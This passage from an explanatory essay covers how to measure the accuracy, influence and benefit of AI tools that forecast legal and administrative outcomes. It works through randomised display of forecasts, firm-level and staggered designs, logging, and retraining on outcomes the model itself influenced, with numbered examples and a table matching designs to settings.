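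Applicants also need answers to conditional questions, such as how much an amendment would improve their chances, but these tests mostly leave such questions out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

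Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, if mainly weak applications get amended, amended applications may succeed less often than others even though amending helps. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Researchers can't replay a court case, so random assignment is the nearest substitute.

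### Forecasts already in use

The startup Theo Ai sells litigation forecasts to law firms and companies and hopes eventually to be "pricing every single lawsuit", according to SiliconANGLE's *Legal AI startup Theo Ai lands $3.4M* (2025). Litigation funders, which pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, also use its tool. One of them, Mustang Litigation Funding, selects cases with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs*. The company puts the tool's accuracy at 95.6%, which means little without the base rate.

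Other products forecast smaller steps in a case. The ABA Journal describes Pre/Dicta, which predicts whether a particular US judge will grant a motion to dismiss, using data that include the judge's age, background and political affiliation. Bardash's *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool* reports on a survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 US law firms in early 2026. Most considered AI at least somewhat reliable at predicting outcomes, but lawyers more often used it to look for weaknesses in their own strategy. The influence of a forecast used this way is hard to trace, because the forecast may change an argument without changing whether the client sues or settles.

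Insurers face plaintiffs' firms that use AI to find the cases most likely to produce a large jury award, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026). The headline of Rabb's (2026) *Insurance Journal* article, *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements*, attributes rising payouts to such tools. A selection effect could produce the same increase. If firms pursue only the cases with the largest expected awards, the average award rises even if juries decide cases as they did before.

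### Holding forecasts back

The simplest way to measure a forecaster's accuracy without influencing the outcome is to keep its forecasts hidden until each case ends, as in the test suggested for undecided cases at the Strasbourg court. The tester gives every forecast, with a time stamp, to someone independent, because otherwise the operator could wait for the outcomes and publish only the successful forecasts.

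Testing a forecaster with its forecasts hidden works in any court, however small, and needs no cooperation from the judges. It can't show what would happen if people saw the forecasts, and the parties may still see similar ones from a rival tool trained on the same records. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that the right comparison is with an organisation's current practice, since nobody can observe a world without the model once it is deployed. For a buyer, that is the useful comparison. At one Seattle law firm, for example, a lawyer valued cases by talking to colleagues down the hallway, according to Stanford Law School's *Predict.Law* (2026). But an operator can still observe what happens without the model after deployment by hiding its forecasts for some cases chosen at random.

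### Showing forecasts to a random half

Suppose a model forecasts the decisions on 1,000 filings, and its operator shows the forecast to the applicant in a random 500. The agency approves 300 of the 500 hidden filings, or 60%, and 375 of the 500 shown ones, or 75%. The effect of showing the forecasts is therefore 15 percentage points. By chance one half may contain somewhat stronger filings, so the estimate has a margin of error:

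1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.057

The effect is 15 points, give or take about 6. The Mexico City trial used this kind of comparison for workers' lawsuits.

Testers have to measure accuracy on the hidden half, where the forecasts could not affect the result. Suppose the model forecasts 300 approvals and 200 refusals in each half. The table shows two ways people might react.

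| Group of 500 filings | Approved, of 300 forecast approvals | Approved, of 200 forecast refusals | Approval rate | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts hidden | 250 | 50 | 60% | 80% |
| Shown to applicants, who heed the warnings | 250 | 125 | 75% | 65% |
| Shown to officials, who follow every forecast | 300 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

When applicants heed the warnings, the model's accuracy drops to 65%, below the 75% it would get by always predicting approval. An operator who looked only at that figure might scrap a tool that was doing what its users wanted. Some US school districts forecast which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the districts intend these forecasts to change the result.

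When officials follow every forecast, accuracy rises to 100%, but the approval rate stays at 60%. Comparing the overall rates would suggest that the forecasts had no effect, even though the agency approved 50 filings it would have refused and refused 50 it would have approved. The tester can detect these changes only by comparing the hidden and shown halves separately for forecast approvals and forecast refusals.

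### Reporting accuracy, influence and benefit separately

For the applicants in this example, an honest report would put the model's accuracy at 80%, give or take 3.5 points, and its influence on approvals at 15 points, give or take 6. Neither number shows whether the 75 extra approvals were good decisions, because the applicants may have fixed real defects or just learned which words to avoid.

Measuring the benefit requires a separate standard. The agency could ask experienced reviewers to judge a random sample of final decisions from both halves, without telling them who had seen a forecast, and then compare the share of sound decisions in each half. It could not review just the 75 extra approvals, because nobody knows which of the 375 approved applicants would otherwise have failed. In lawsuits, the tester could compare how much money the parties kept, as the Mexico City researchers did.

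A forecast that helps one group can harm another. If a forecast helps defendants settle for less, their lawyers will call it a success. The tester should therefore decide before the test begins whose gains and losses to count, and the company that sells the forecasts should not make that choice alone.

### Cases that never reach a decision

An approval rate of 75% could also come entirely from withdrawals. Suppose that 100 of the applicants who see a forecast withdraw, and that the agency would have refused them all. The agency then decides 400 filings in that half and approves 300, or 75%. The hidden half still has a 60% approval rate, so the forecasts seem to have added 15 percentage points, even though the agency approved 300 filings in each half.

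Counting every filing in the group it started in, whether or not the agency decides it, fixes this. Approvals are then 60% in both groups, and withdrawals are 20% in one and zero in the other. The forecaster should also give separate chances for approval, refusal and withdrawal, because a model that forecasts only decisions cannot be right when an applicant withdraws.

Late decisions cause a similar distortion if one result takes longer than another. The tester can reduce it by fixing a follow-up date in advance, using the same interval for both halves, and reporting undecided filings separately.

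### When users influence one another

Randomly choosing which filings' forecasts to show works badly when the same lawyer handles many filings. A lawyer who sees forecasts for half of a firm's applications will learn what the model marks as a weakness and correct it in the other half. If this raised the approval rate for applications with hidden forecasts from 60% to 68%, while the rate for those with visible forecasts stayed at 75%, the measured effect would fall from 15 points to 7, even though the forecasts were helping more applicants.

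The operator can avoid this by assigning whole law firms to see forecasts or not. This makes the result less certain, because filings from the same firm tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 1,000 filings come from 20 firms with 50 filings each, and the correlation between the results of two filings from the same firm is 0.05. The estimated effect is still 15 points, but its margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 1.9, to about 11 points.

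Officials also carry habits from one case to the next. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the score in even-numbered cases and not in odd-numbered ones. The score forecast defendants' behaviour, but the same design could test forecasts of officials' decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that judges who see a score in only half their cases may treat it differently from judges who always see one.

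Suppose that following the score every time would raise the detention rate by 20 points. Suppose also that when a judge disagrees with the score, the chance that the judge follows it is 20% plus 0.6 times the share of cases in which the judge sees a score. In a case-by-case trial that shows the score in half the cases, the judge would follow it 50% of the time, and the measured effect would be 10 points. With a score in every case, the judge would follow it 80% of the time and the effect would be 16 points, so the trial would understate the effect of showing the score in every case. A trial can also overstate that effect, because a judge who gets too many warnings may start to ignore them, and a trial that shows only half of the warnings would miss this.

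These are assumptions about how judges behave, not findings. The Dane County researchers looked for carry-over between cases and found no significant evidence of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test held constant the share of cases that had a score, so it could not detect an effect of changing that share. Assigning some judges to see every score and others none would settle the question, but requires more than one judge.

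Reactions can also change as people get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose giving some officials the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. Suppose the results in the sixth month are as follows.

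| Officials | Sound decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never seen a forecast | 80% |
| See forecasts for the first time this month | 86% |
| Have seen forecasts every month | 82% |
| Saw forecasts for five months, then lost them | 76% |

The forecasts improve decisions by six points at first, but only by two after months of use. Officials who lose the forecasts do four points worse than those who never had them, which suggests they have lost some of their own skill. A trial that compared only the first and third rows would find a small benefit and miss the decline. But the design needs many officials. A 12-month trial with monthly changes has 24 schedules, so it needs at least 24 people to put one on each, and many more for a precise result. The design also assumes the model stays the same throughout.

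### Many parties using one model

If Theo Ai succeeded in pricing every lawsuit, both sides in a case might consult the same forecast. Hiding it from the plaintiff would achieve little if the defendant quoted it in negotiations, so the tester would have to hide it from both sides. Only the seller could do that, and even then the two sides might get a similar forecast from a rival's tool.

A trial with a few users can also miss effects of widespread use. If one funder wrongly rejects a type of claim, another may take it, but if all funders use the same model, that type of claim may disappear from the courts. Fybish and Susnjak warn that firms whose predictions have enough influence can steer people towards outcomes that profit the firms. A seller whose tool set the going price of settlements would have that kind of influence.

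Raji and Liu point to experiments that vary the share of people who receive a treatment, such as the share of job seekers treated in different labour markets. A court system could do the same by offering forecasts to no law firms in some districts, half in others and all in the rest. In the districts where half the firms get forecasts, the other firms' cases would show whether the tool affects people who never see it. If those cases settle for less than cases in districts without forecasts, the tool's users may be gaining partly at other people's expense.

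### Varying the forecast

Randomly choosing who sees a forecast lets a tester measure the effect of seeing it, but not whether its content matters. Some applicants might have rechecked their filings after seeing any official-looking sheet of paper. To find out, the tester can show different forecasts to similar people.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning favourable and unfavourable forecasts at random and comparing the outcomes. If a and b are the chances of approval after each forecast, they estimate that each group needs at least

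n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases to detect the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. With chances of 60% and 75%, n is about 75. That is optimistic, because with 75 cases per group the expected result falls exactly on the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 150 per group. If the chances are 60% and 63%, the formula gives about 2,000 per group, and 80% reliability takes about 4,100.

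Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset made to study this effect, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. In the men's section the position had a tiny but statistically significant effect, yet tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. The example shows how hard small effects are to find, but it is weak evidence about legal forecasts because an item's position on a page isn't a prediction.

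Random forecasts would be indefensible in most legal settings, because a worker with a strong claim might abandon it after a random forecast of defeat. A safer test randomly chooses which of two honest forecasts a person sees, such as 45% or 60% from two equally accurate models, or whether they see a single figure or a range. These differences are smaller, so the test needs more cases. As described earlier, comparing only overall approval rates can also miss effects, because a forecast that helps some applicants and harms others can leave the average unchanged.

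### Logging who saw what

All of these designs need a record of which forecast each person received, when they opened it, which version of the model produced it and what they did next. Many operators keep only the filing and its outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that a model trained only on filings and outcomes can predict badly when a new model gives people different forecasts.

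A log is not always enough to measure a forecast's effect. If a model forecasts refusal for every application that mentions auctions and approval for every other one, researchers cannot use the log to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the subject. The paper proves that this problem arises whenever the same inputs always produce the same forecast, unless researchers can make further assumptions. They cannot solve it by comparing people who opened a forecast with those who did not, because more careful applicants may be more likely to open it.

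Some systems make it possible to estimate a warning's effect without being designed to. The Jiangsu sentencing platform warns judges whose draft sentence differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. If that threshold were 30%, drafts 29% and 31% above the prediction would be nearly alike, but only the second would trigger a warning. Comparing how often judges change drafts just below and just above the threshold would give a good estimate of the warning's effect there, unless judges knew the threshold and chose sentences just inside it.

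### Retraining on outcomes the model shaped

The log also helps prevent errors in training the next model. In the example of the 1,000 filings, the model forecast refusal for 400. The agency approved 25% of those whose applicants did not see the forecast, and 62.5% of those whose applicants did. A new model trained on all 400 without separating the two groups would learn an approval rate of 44%, which is wrong for both.

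If the operator had shown every forecast, the new model would give the weak filings a 62.5% chance of approval. Their applicants might then see no need to amend, and the approval rate could fall back towards 25%. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses the same problem in hospitals, where models can become "victims of their own success" because doctors act on the risks the models identify. One remedy is to keep hiding the forecasts for a small random group and train the next model on that group.

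Another option is to forecast the outcome under stated conditions, such as 25% if the applicant changes nothing and 65% if the applicant adds a missing test. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast of this kind exists as long as the forecast affects the decision only through the stated conditions. The 65% stays correct however many applicants add the test, but it may not if the official deciding the application also sees the forecast. Ordinary scoring rules may still reward a false answer even when a correct forecast exists.

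### Comparing places before and after adoption

Often a court buys the software without a randomised trial. Suppose its settlement rate rises from 40% to 52% in the following year, while the rate at a similar court without the software rises from 41% to 48%. Something that affected both courts, such as a new law on costs, may account for seven points of the first court's 12-point rise, which leaves an estimated effect of five points.

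This estimate is right only if the two courts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But a court with a growing backlog may install a forecasting tool in the same month that it hires conciliators and presses judges to encourage settlement. Data from several earlier years can show whether the two courts had been following the same trend, but they can't rule out another change that began at the same time as the software. If a ministry plans to equip 30 courts over three years anyway, it can choose the order by lot and use the courts still waiting as a fair comparison, at little extra cost.

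### Objections to running such tests

Withholding a useful forecast may be unfair. In the example, hiding the forecasts from 500 applicants meant about 75 fewer approvals, and some of those applicants may have deserved one. But nobody knows before the trial whether the forecasts help, and the cancer model in the previous section was accurate but harmful. An operator could instead hide one forecast in ten, which would mean about 15 fewer approvals rather than 75, but would widen the margin of error on the effect from 6 points to about 10. It seems reasonable to start by hiding half the forecasts and, once the effect is clear, to hide only a small share for as long as the model is in use.

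The objection is stronger when a forecast could keep someone out of prison or prevent a deportation. It is weaker when the readers are officials, because a forecast that sways an official may harm the applicant. Showing forecasts to only one side in a lawsuit is unfair in a different way, which the tester can avoid by showing them to both sides or neither.

Small samples are harder to overcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too small to detect and testing is costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to use a model at all. That seems too strict for a court with 60 cases a year, where a three-percentage-point effect would change about two decisions. The same effect would change 3,000 decisions at an agency that decides 100,000 applications, but that agency has more than enough cases to detect it.

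The law and the model may also change during a test. A randomised comparison remains valid after a new statute, because the statute applies to both groups, but the result may not hold under later statutes. An update to the model is a bigger problem, because the trial then measures the average effect of two versions. The tester should use the same version throughout or analyse the periods before and after the update separately, and repeat a smaller trial after any large change.

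### Matching the design to the setting

| Setting | Suitable design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court with few cases, such as the US Supreme Court | Held-back forecasts over several years | Accuracy | Too few cases to measure influence |
| Many applicants who rarely share a lawyer | Random display by filing | Accuracy and influence | Some applicants miss a useful warning |
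| Law firms that file often | Random display by firm | Accuracy and influence | Wide margin of error |
| Officials who see forecasts every day | Random start and stop dates for each official | Influence, and how it changes with use | Needs dozens of officials |
| Courts installing the same software | Random order of adoption | Influence when everyone uses it | Takes years |
| A public price or a published model | Comparison with similar bodies that it does not affect | A rough estimate of influence | Other changes at the same time |

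A patent office could randomly choose which law firms receive forecasts for their draft applications, hide the forecasts from examiners, and have other examiners review a sample of the decisions without knowing which firms received them. The operator of a prediction market on FDA decisions can't hide prices from a random half of investors, but it could delay the launch of some contracts at random and compare how companies behave before and after their contracts launch with how companies behave over the same period when their contracts are delayed. Because so few drugs come up for a decision each year, this test would detect only a very large effect.
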